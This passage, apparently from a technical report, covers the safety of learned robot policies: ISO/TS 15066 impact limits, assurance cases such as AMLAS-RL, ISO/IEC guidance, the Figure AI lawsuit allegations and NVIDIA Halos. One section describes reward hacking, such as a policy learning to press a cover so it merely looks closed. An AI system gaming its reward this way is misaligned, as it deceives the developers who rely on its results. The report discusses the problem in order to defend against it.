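This is the impact formula used earlier, solved for speed and with the reduced mass in place of the robot's mass. For the chest, ISO/TS 15066 gives a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25 N/mm, or 25,000 N/m. For the robot, it takes half the mass of the moving parts plus the load, so an arm with 16 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load counts as 10 kg. The reduced mass is then 10 × 40 / 50 = 8 kg, and the speed limit is

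v = 280 / √(8 × 25,000) = 0.63 m/s

At that speed, the robot carries about 2 J of energy. Roughly 1.6 J of this compresses the chest by 11 mm, and the rest moves the robot and the person along together.

The result depends on several things that a developer can change and on some that are uncertain:

| Contact with the chest | Force limit | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kg robot | 280 N | 0.63 m/s |
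| 5 kg robot | 280 N | 0.84 m/s |
| 100 kg robot | 280 N | 0.33 m/s |
| 10 kg robot, person's back against a wall | 280 N | 0.56 m/s |
| 10 kg robot, Fraunhofer limit | 110 N | 0.25 m/s |

The person against the wall can't recoil, so the calculation uses the robot's whole mass instead of the reduced mass. Zanella and colleagues recommend this stricter calculation wherever the robot could trap someone, because ISO/TS 15066 only lowers the force limit in such cases and doesn't change the masses. Even at 0.56 m/s, the robot would have to reduce its push to 140 N within half a second.

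For the last row, Behrens and Zimmermann warn against combining new force limits with old stiffness values. Doing so makes little difference for the breastbone, because they measured a stiffness of 25.6 N/mm there, almost the same as the old value.

A robot's speed limit is lower for collisions with a person's hand than with the chest. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* gives limits of up to 0.26 m/s for the UR10e and 0.32 m/s for the KUKA iiwa, two commercial robot arms, when striking the back of the hand.

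### Too strict or too loose

*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) calls the speed limit "severely conservative". It objects, among other things, that ISO/TS 15066 assumes a collision with no rebound, whereas real bodies bounce back a little. Zanella and colleagues answer convincingly that the force peaks before any rebound begins, so the rebound can't change the peak. The same formula can be derived without any assumption about rebound.

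The other objection is that half the moving mass is a crude estimate of a robot's effective mass in a collision, which depends on its posture and the direction of the blow. Zanella and colleagues agree that the estimate is often too high, which slows the robot more than necessary, but it can also be too low. If an arm estimated at 10 kg has an effective mass of 20 kg in some posture, a blow to the chest at 0.63 m/s produces about 360 N instead of 280 N. A learned policy may use postures that its developers didn't expect, so they would do well to calculate the effective mass for the postures in its recorded movements.

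A more basic criticism is that the limits are based on pain rather than injury. Behrens and Pliske found that pain began at forces far below those that can cause severe injury, and their volunteers' insurer never paid a claim. In most blunt contacts, then, a person hit at the limit will probably feel it but not need treatment. But a push of 100 N on the chest may cause no pain and still send someone down a flight of stairs.

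Heavy robots are more likely to push a person along after impact. When a 100 kg robot reaches the chest at its limit of 0.33 m/s, it carries 5.5 J, but the chest has absorbed only 1.6 J when the force peaks. The remaining energy pushes the person along at about 0.24 m/s. Zanella and colleagues warn that this later motion needs attention as well as the peak force. The speed formula doesn't account for it.

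Sharp tools reach pressure limits at low force. A screwdriver tip with an area of 1 mm² would reach the limit for the breastbone at 1.2 N, and almost any useful task needs more force than that. The developer therefore has to cover the tip, turn it away from people or keep people out of reach. Behrens and Pliske tested blunt and slightly rounded shapes, so their figures don't show how easily a point pierces skin.

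### Measuring a contact

To check a real robot, a tester puts a measuring device where the person would be, lets the robot hit it and compares the readings with the limits. *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object (peak pressure)* (2021) describes such a procedure for when the robot crushes a body part against an obstacle. The force can peak and then settle to a steady push, so the tester needs to record the force over time, not only its peak.

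The device has to yield like the body part it replaces. Behrens and Zimmermann describe a plate on a spring, covered with a soft layer that imitates flesh and a thin film that measures pressure. The layer has to be firmer than real flesh because the film wrinkles on very soft material and then shows pressures that don't exist.

A device can also be too soft. Behrens and Zimmermann used their data on volunteers to calculate stiffnesses from 1.7 N/mm for the abdomen to 233 N/mm for the forehead. When they pressed a small block against the stiffest of the five springs they considered, together with the soft layer, the combined stiffness was only 74 N/mm. By the impact formula, such a device could measure little more than half the force that the same blow would exert on a forehead.

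For a robot that repeats one programmed path, a tester can measure the contact force at the few places where it could hit someone. A learned policy may take a slightly different path each time, so the tester has to find its fastest and heaviest movements first, for example with the sweeps and adversarial searches described earlier, or rely on a separate speed limit that applies whatever the policy does.

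### Who and what the standard covers

ISO 10218 applies to industrial robots in workplaces. Part 2 does not apply to robots used for:

- law enforcement, the military, or work in air, in space or under water
- medicine, healthcare or aids for people with physical impairments
- services to the public, or consumer use at home
- lifting or transporting people

ISO also lists hazards that Part 2 doesn't cover, including those that arise "when the public or non-working adults have access". Part 1 describes an industrial environment as one that excludes the public and admits only working adults.

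The standard therefore did not cover the humanoids that kicked children in a museum and an amusement park, nor would it cover a boxing match in front of paying spectators. A company could still use the force limits as a guide, and ISO/TS 15066 suggests that its principles can be useful in other areas of robotics. But meeting limits derived from tests on consenting adults would not show that a performance is safe for children.

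ISO's standard for industrial robots only partly covers even a humanoid in a warehouse. Its definition of an industrial robot includes an arm mounted on a mobile platform, but Part 2 leaves out the hazards of the platform's movement. The standard could therefore apply to the humanoid's arms as they lift a box, but not to the danger of the whole machine falling on someone.

### Performance levels

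A force limit protects someone only if the robot enforces it reliably. In machinery standards, a safety function is a part of the control system whose failure would raise the risk of injury. An example is a monitor that stops the arm when its speed exceeds 0.6 m/s. ISO 13849-1, a general standard that ISO 10218 refers to, grades these functions by performance level, from "a" (least reliable) to "e" (most reliable). Level d allows fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours of operation. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required level d by default, and Annex C of the new Part 2 sets requirements for individual functions.

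The safety level applies to the whole chain of sensors, processors and software. A speed monitor on a certified processor can't detect that the arm is moving too fast if its only sensor freezes at zero. Designers therefore often use two sensors and two processors that check each other and stop the robot when they disagree. They also have to show that the software meets its specification.

A neural network rarely qualifies, for several reasons:

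- Its errors are usually not random breakdowns. The network can run exactly as built and still give the wrong answer for an unfamiliar input.
- Duplication doesn't help much. Two processors that run the same network will agree on the same wrong answer, and two networks trained on the same data may share many of their mistakes.
- Nobody can check a network line by line against a specification, because its behaviour comes from millions of numbers that no engineer chose.

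Testing alone can't easily fill the gap. By the 3/n bound given earlier, it takes three million hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a function fails less than once in a million hours. Running day and night, one robot would need more than 340 years to reach that total, and a fleet of 1,000 would need about four months.

Developers can avoid the problem by giving the policy no safety function and relying on a run-time limit with the required performance level. The clip on the distance between gripper and target is simple enough for this role, but to count as a safety function it would also need suitable sensors and processors and a reliable way to stop the motors.

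One fixed force limit can protect people and still allow the task when the task needs only modest force. Closing the snap-fit buckle, for example, takes 15 N, far below the 140 N limit for a clamped hand. A fixed limit works poorly when the task needs more force than a person can bear. A robot that pushes itself off the floor with 300 N would trip a 140 N monitor every time, and a higher setting would no longer protect someone's hand under its foot. For such tasks, the safety function has to keep people out of reach, which requires detecting them reliably, and many detectors are themselves neural networks.

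### Robots that balance

Most safety functions for industrial robots work by stopping the robot, but a humanoid without power can collapse onto someone. ISO is therefore working on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have legs or wheels. It is due by mid-2028.

Until then, makers of industrial humanoids have no dedicated ISO standard that defines a safe stop for a machine that has to balance. They can use the limits in ISO 10218 for blows from the arms, but they have to make their own safety case for falls. Since the new standard is also for industrial robots, it may not help with robots in shopping malls or homes.

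### Safety behaviour that changes after delivery

The European Union's 2023 Machinery Regulation will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but an independent body must assess certain products. These include safety components and built-in systems that use machine learning to perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Control systems with such behaviour must not cause the machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space.

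A policy that keeps learning on the factory floor is clearly self-evolving. The wording is less clear about a policy trained in simulation and then frozen, which doesn't change after delivery but whose rules nobody wrote by hand. If the network performs a safety function, a cautious manufacturer would ask an independent body about both cases.

The rule on independent assessment depends on whether the network performs the safety function. If a network inserts pegs and a conventional monitor limits the force, the network doesn't perform that function, so this rule wouldn't apply to it. If the network decides whether the object in the gripper's path is a connector or a finger, and the robot changes its force limit accordingly, the rule may well apply.

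### The lawsuit against Figure AI

A lawsuit against Figure AI, an American maker of humanoid robots, shows how hard the pain limits can be to use. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, filed it on 21 November 2025 in a federal court in Northern California (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025). He alleges that Figure dismissed him days after he raised safety concerns.

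Gruendel alleges that impacts from Figure's F.02 humanoid reached twenty times the pain threshold. Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Gruendel also claims the company's robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull, and that one malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch-deep gash into a steel refrigerator door. Gruendel says that he warned the chief executive and the chief engineer, and that Figure "gutted" his safety plan in the month it closed a large investment round. He is seeking damages and a jury trial.

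Figure denies this and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance. It calls his allegations falsehoods that it will discredit in court. There seems to be no published report of a ruling or settlement as of October 2026, so these claims remain allegations.

Converting the alleged factor of twenty into newtons requires knowing which threshold it refers to. Twenty times the limit would be 2,800 N for a clamped chest, 5,600 N for a brief impact on the chest, and 2,600 N for an impact on the forehead, using the Fraunhofer limit of 130 N. The measured force also depends on the stiffness of the measuring device.

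The impact formula can at least show whether such a factor is physically plausible. An arm with 5 kg of moving mass that strikes a fixed target as stiff as a forehead (233 N/mm) would produce 2,600 N at about 2.4 m/s, which a quick robot arm could reach. A 10 kg robot striking a chest that is free to recoil would have to move at more than 12 m/s to produce 5,600 N, which is much less likely. The allegation is therefore plausible for a hard target, but the calculation is not evidence that it is true.

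Even a confirmed factor of twenty wouldn't prove that the robot could break a skull. Pain studies stop at the first slight pain, so they provide no data on fractures, and flesh and bone may respond differently at twenty times the force. Showing that the robot could break a skull would require separate injury data. But a blow at twenty times the limit would violate ISO/TS 15066 whether or not it broke a bone.

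Thubron reports that Figure has forecast more than 200,000 robots in factories and homes by 2029. The contact limits could apply to the arms of the factory robots, but Part 2 of ISO 10218 excludes robots in homes, where children and older people would be within reach.

### Damage to objects and other robots

No general standard appears to limit the force a robot may apply to an object or to another robot. The scope and contents of ISO 10218-2 mention limits for the human body but none for workpieces, furniture or other machines. Some products have their own specifications, such as the insertion force on a connector's data sheet, but these differ from part to part.

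Meeting the force limits for people doesn't protect objects. A policy that never exceeds 140 N can still crack a lid that bears only 12 N. Limits set for objects don't protect people either, since a steel bearing may easily withstand a 500 N push that would injure a hand caught behind it.

No standard seems to set a limit on contact force between two boxing robots with nobody nearby. The makers could base a limit on damage tests with spare robots, or accept the damage as part of the sport. A buyer or an insurer would then have to judge the makers' own evidence, because there is no published figure to compare it with.

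## The argument that a learned policy is safe enough to use

A maker uses an assurance case to present safety evidence to a buyer, an insurer or an inspector. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) defines one as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular application and environment. The claim is what the maker wants to show, such as that a robot arm won't injure the worker beside it. The evidence consists of measurements, tests and calculations, and the argument is the reasoning that connects them to the claim. The context is the setting in which the claim applies, such as one product on one bench with trained adults nearby.

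Suppose an arm makes 3,000 test presses without exceeding 25 N. To conclude that the arm is safe, we also have to show that 25 N harms nobody and that the test presses resemble the ones the arm will make at work.

### AMLAS and its version for reinforcement learning

AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building an assurance case while developing a machine-learning component. It has six stages, each with a reusable pattern for its part of the argument. If a test shows the component doesn't meet a requirement, the team goes back to an earlier stage. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applied AMLAS to a component that helps a car brake for pedestrians, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence in the full process.

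The original method suits supervised learning, in which a network learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. A policy trained by reinforcement produces its own data by acting, so there is no fixed set to inspect. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) therefore adapts the method as AMLAS-RL. It replaces the datasets with a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. An independent team writes the verification plan, and the developers can't see it while they build the policy.

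Their worked example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out, spend little time in unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle:

| Stage | What the team produces | In the vehicle example |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Safety requirements for the learned component | Reach the goal in at least 60% of missions, spend at most 20 time steps in unsafe zones, collide in at most 10% of missions |
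| Requirements | The same requirements in a form engineers can use | No change, because the policy fully controls the vehicle |
| Data | The three plans | 500 training episodes, 1,000 internal trials and separate verification tests |
| Learning | The policy and a log of design choices | A reward for approaching the goal, with penalties for unsafe zones and collisions |
| Verification | The independent team's results | 500 random trials, 250 starts near the obstacle and a mathematical model of the vehicle |
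| Deployment | Tests of the whole system and a log of errors | Described but not carried out |

The policy met the requirements in the developers' own trials and in the random verification trials. It failed two of them when the vehicle started 20 to 30 cm from the obstacle:

| Measure | Developers' trials | Random verification | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
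| Average time steps in unsafe zones | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 |
| Collisions | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the data stage to revise the plans. The example shows why a second team should choose difficult starting positions, but its tests include too few trials to establish whether the policy meets the 60% requirement in either setting. A success rate of 60.2% over 1,000 trials has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and the margin for 250 trials is about six.

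The requirement also limits the time spent in unsafe zones during each mission, but the test results are averages across missions. If half the missions spent no time in the zones and the other half spent 32 steps there, the average would be 16 steps, and half the missions would break the limit.

The published formulas also appear to contain two errors. The mathematical check swaps the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so as printed it requires a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reward formula subtracts a negative penalty, which would reward the robot for entering unsafe zones. The results fit the intended meaning, so these are probably misprints, but reviewers of an assurance case have to look for such errors.

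AMLAS-RL has not yet been shown to work for a physical robot. Imrie and colleagues assume that their simulator captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly, and they leave evidence of transfer from simulation to reality for future work with a real wheeled robot. They mention an earlier safety case for a reinforcement-learned component on a physical vehicle, the Quanser QCar, but that project applied only three AMLAS stages, after the component had been built. The delivery example also involves no deliberate contact, so it gives no guidance on measuring force.

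### What ISO and IEC say about AI in safety systems

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control systems and protective devices working correctly. ISO and its sister body for electrical standards, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), published *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). As a technical report, it describes methods but sets no requirements. It notes that established functional safety standards don't cover AI, and that some forbid it.

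ISO and IEC classify uses of AI by their effect on safety. At level A, the AI is part of a safety system. At level B, engineers use the AI only to develop the safety system. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for instance by changing how often a protective device has to act. Level D requires enough separation that the AI can't affect the safety function at all. The AI may keep learning in operation only at level D.

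A policy that presses parts while a conventional device limits its force belongs at level C rather than level D if it often pushes too hard. The device then has to act more often, which is ISO/IEC's example of level C. The maker would therefore need evidence about the policy as well as the device.

A successor with requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. BSI, the British standards body, explains that existing general standards don't comprehensively address AI in safety-critical systems. Part 1 will also cover conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from DIN, the German standards body. Comments on a committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026. The wording can still change, so makers can't yet rely on it.

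### An invented snap-fit cell

The following factory cell and its measurements are invented. An arm presses plastic covers onto housings, and each cover has a latch that closes at 20 N. A worker across the bench loads the housings and removes the finished products, so the worker's hand can end up under the tool. The developers trained the arm's policy in simulation and then froze it.

They limit the case to these operating conditions:

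- one model of cover and housing, from one supplier
- covers no more than 2 mm out of position
- a room temperature between 15 and 30 °C
- one trained adult within reach, and nobody else

To protect the part, the developers set the force ceiling at 25 N, which is 5 N above the 20 N needed and well below the 40 N that broke the weakest of 60 covers in their damage tests. The task needs almost no force before the latch's tongue enters its slot, so they set the ceiling for that stage at 5 N.

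The hand needs separate limits. The published figures for the back of a clamped hand are 140 N and 190 N/cm², and the developers would check the figures for fingers too. A force of 25 N is far below 140 N, but the tip of the tongue has an area of only 0.05 cm², so pressing on a finger with 25 N would produce a pressure of 500 N/cm². At 5 N, the pressure would be 100 N/cm². The arm may therefore use 25 N only when the tongue is 3 mm inside the slot, where no finger fits.

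The arm also has to approach slowly. With a moving mass of 3 kg and a contact stiffness of 20,000 N/m, the impact formula gives a peak force of 4.9 N at 2 cm/s. If contact with a finger were four times as stiff, the peak force would double to 9.8 N and the pressure would reach 196 N/cm², just above the limit. The developers therefore have to measure this contact rather than rely on the calculation.

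They decide before testing which results would stop deployment:

| What they have to show | Evidence | What would stop deployment |
|---|---|---|
| The covers survive | Damage tests and inspection after every trial | A latch that cracks at 25 N or less |
| The arm stays within the ceilings | 30,000 presses on the real arm, with a separate sensor under the fixture | A press above 25 N, or above 5 N before the tongue is in the slot |
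| A trapped finger is safe | Slow presses and impacts on an instrumented finger | A reading above either hand limit |
| The run-time limit works | Tests with deliberately disabled sensors | A fault that the limit doesn't detect |
| The policy rarely needs the limit | A count of interventions during the presses | More than one intervention in 1,000 presses |

At ten seconds each, 30,000 presses take about 83 hours. If no press exceeds its force ceiling, the 3/n bound puts the true rate of exceeding it below 0.01%, provided the trials match normal use.

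### Premise: the force limit prevents the harm

The damage tests alone don't justify the 25 N ceiling. By the same bound, 60 unbroken covers are compatible with up to 5% of covers breaking below 25 N. In a cell that makes 3,000 presses a day, a 5% rate would break 150 covers a day.

The developers can answer with the measured strengths. If the 60 covers broke at 50 N on average with a standard deviation of 4 N, then 25 N is more than six standard deviations below the average, and almost no cover would be that weak if the strengths follow a bell curve. An air bubble in the plastic could still make a latch much weaker, so inspecting the covers from all 30,000 presses is better evidence.

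The published limits for the hand are based on pain in adult volunteers, and the studies disagree. The force of 25 N is less than a fifth of the 140 N limit, which leaves enough margin for this uncertainty. The pressure margin is smaller, but the developers could halve the pressure by rounding the tongue to double its contact area. ISO/IEC rank such design changes first, ahead of protective devices and warnings.

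### Premise: the training objective reflects the limit

A policy can earn a high reward and still exceed its force limit. In He and Deng's simulations, this happened in about one in nine attempts, although the reward penalised force close to the limit. The reward may also measure the wrong thing. If it counts a cover as closed once the top is low enough, the policy can learn to push down one corner and leave the latch open.

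Reward hacking means earning reward through behaviour the developers didn't want. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a delivery vehicle that learns always to drive in reverse, which could endanger its load. ISO/IEC suggest that an independent system could check whether the reward is deserved. In the snap-fit cell, a camera could inspect the latch and a worker could pull on a sample of finished covers.

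Developers can best defend this premise by claiming only that a penalty for excess force gives them a reason to expect few violations. They can then count how many occur in real presses. The training objective still belongs in the case because a reviewer may notice a mismatch between it and the required force limit before any test reveals the problem. For example, training may have limited only the average force when the requirement limits the force of every press.

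### Premise: the tests cover the conditions of use

A low overall failure rate can hide a much higher one in a rare condition. Suppose 1% of covers arrive slightly crooked. The 30,000 presses would then include only about 300 crooked covers, so even with no violations, the trials bound the violation rate for crooked covers at about 1%. If a worn mould later made half the covers crooked, the overall rate could be as high as 0.5%, which is 50 times the overall bound from the trials.

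The developers can reply by deliberately testing the rare condition. If the robot completes 3,000 presses on crooked covers without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate for such covers falls to 0.1%. The developers can also enforce the stated conditions by using a barcode reader to reject other products and a thermometer to stop work below 15 °C.

ISO/IEC warn that simple limits on inputs are unlikely to detect gaps in the training data. For example, a cover 2 mm out of position, at 15 °C, under a worn tool might satisfy every limit even though the policy never practised with that combination of conditions. A search for the worst case may find such a combination. After deployment, the developers should treat every intervention by the run-time limit as a new test case and stop the cell if interventions become more common.

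ISO/IEC also expect developers to validate a simulator before using its results as evidence. The simulator has to suit its purpose, reveal faults, work as specified and match real data. For this cell, the real data have to include contact forces.

### Premise: an independent limit catches the rest

The policy's quality matters even with a reliable run-time limit. Suppose the policy commands more than 25 N in one press in 1,000, which is three times a day, and the limit fails to stop one such command in 10,000. An excessive press then occurs about once in nine years. If a worse policy commanded more than 25 N in one press in ten, the same limit would let an excessive press through about every 33 days.

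The calculation assumes that the policy and the limit fail independently. If both use the wrist sensor and it starts to read 10 N too low, the policy pushes harder and the limit doesn't react. The developers can give the limit its own sensor under the fixture. They can also mount the tool on a spring that gives way at 30 N, which is above the working force and below the weakest cover's 40 N. The spring works without software. However, a slow push by the robot's elbow would bypass both the spring and the fixture sensor, so the arm also needs a joint-torque limit.

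Timing is another difficulty. ISO/IEC point out that a monitor has to act while the machine can still reach a safe state. An arm has inertia, so it can't stop instantly. In this cell, the slow approach deals with the first impact. After that, the safe response is to move the tool back up, because an arm that stops and holds its position can keep a finger trapped.

### Premise: retraining reopens the case

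A retrained policy may behave differently even if the developers changed only one term of the reward. ISO/IEC make a related point about systems that keep learning, whose behaviour moves away from what the developers tested. The practical objection to redoing the whole safety case for every update is the cost, which may lead a company to leave a known fault in place or describe a large update as a small one.

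The cost is lower if the developers record what each piece of evidence depends on. A new policy doesn't change how strong the covers are, and a new plastic doesn't change how the force limit handles a failed sensor:

| Change | Evidence to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained policy | Simulation tests, the 30,000 presses, the count of interventions |
| New plastic or supplier | Damage tests, presses with the new covers |
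| New tool tip | Instrumented-finger tests, presses |
| New software for the run-time limit | Sensor-fault tests, presses that trigger the limit |

Retraining is one of several changes in the table that should reopen the case. After retraining, the developers have to check that the unchanged evidence still applies. If the new policy makes the robot approach at a different angle, another edge of the cover may touch a finger, so they have to repeat the pressure test.

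### The same argument for a martial-arts show

Now suppose the company wants to use this argument for a humanoid that performs kicks in a shopping centre. Most of it fails:

- **Harm:** The limits for working adults don't apply to children, so the show has to keep spectators out of reach.
- **Training objective:** A reward for copying recorded kicks and staying upright doesn't include spectators.
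- **Conditions of use:** The company can specify one trained adult beside a workbench, but it can't specify who walks through a shopping centre or whether a child will run forward.
- **Independent limit:** A force limit low enough to protect a person would trip whenever the robot stood on one foot.

The premise about retraining still holds, and changes to the choreography or the floor should also reopen the safety case. But repeating the tests can't fix an argument whose other premises are false.

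The company could instead argue that no spectator can come within the robot's reach. This argument would require a barrier that a child can't slip under and a 32 kg robot can't knock over. The evidence would include how far the robot drifts during a routine and where it lands when a joint fails. The force of a kick would then matter little for spectators, but the company would need a separate argument for the staff who enter the area to pick the robot up.

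### Certifying the protective layer or testing the policy

Developers can try to certify only the protective layer and treat the policy as untrusted, or they can gather evidence about the policy itself. Kim and colleagues distinguish formal guarantees from statistical and empirical evidence. They find little formal support for long tasks that involve contact, and limited evidence for safety mechanisms that act within the policy. These gaps favour certifying the protective layer, which is usually simpler and doesn't change when developers retrain the policy.

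A layer that intervenes too readily can remove the benefit of using a learned policy. ISO/IEC warn that simple limits may have this effect by causing a learned component to behave like the limiter.

NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics is an example of this approach. NVIDIA describes a computer with a separate safety processor (IGX Thor), a software foundation (Halos Core), and safety applications that run on top. In one application, warehouse cameras watch a forklift that loads trailers. When the forklift is inside a trailer and the cameras detect no workers in the loading area, the system switches off the forklift's own safety sensors so that the forklift can work faster. The system switches the sensors back on if a worker enters the area.

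The switching logic runs on the safety processor, but it relies on AI to detect people. Another program checks for blocked cameras and unfamiliar images, and restores the forklift's own protection when it finds them. This check is better at catching visible degradation than confident mistakes in ordinary images, and ISO/IEC caution that classifiers often make such mistakes. If the AI missed a worker in this way, the forklift's own sensors would be off when they were needed to protect that worker.

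NVIDIA's documents use "certified", "certifiable", "capable" and "inspected" for different parts of Halos, and these words don't mean the same thing:

| Part of Halos | What NVIDIA claims | What its documents establish |
|---|---|---|
| Safety processor | "SIL 3 capable", referring to the second-highest safety grade in the general standard IEC 61508 | A stated capability, not the certification of a finished robot |
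| Halos Core | Certified to automotive safety standards | Early access for robotics developers |
| Trailer loading | A safety concept for autonomous forklifts | TÜV Rheinland, a testing company, inspected the concept |
| Agility's humanoid Digit | A user of IGX Thor and Halos | Inspection comes before final certification by a third party |

NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* calls the hardware "safety certifiable" in one place and "certified" in another. It refers readers to the current certification documents for the exact configuration and scope.

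NVIDIA says a product earns the label "Halos Certified" when the company's own experts have inspected its documentation, so the label means less than a buyer might expect. NVIDIA's inspection lab checks, among other things, whether a robot maker has integrated Halos correctly, and outside agencies then carry out the final certification. The ANSI National Accreditation Board has accredited the lab as an inspection body, but this accreditation doesn't certify any particular robot. Tech Briefs quotes Laurie Locascio, president of the American National Standards Institute, as saying that the accreditation confirms the programme's competence and impartiality.

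In the snap-fit cell, a system like Halos could slow the arm when a hand comes near. The applications NVIDIA describes concern where people are, not how hard a robot presses, so the developers would still need a separate force limit for the hand. They would also need the trials with real covers, because a protective layer can stop a press at 25 N but can't make the policy close the latch.
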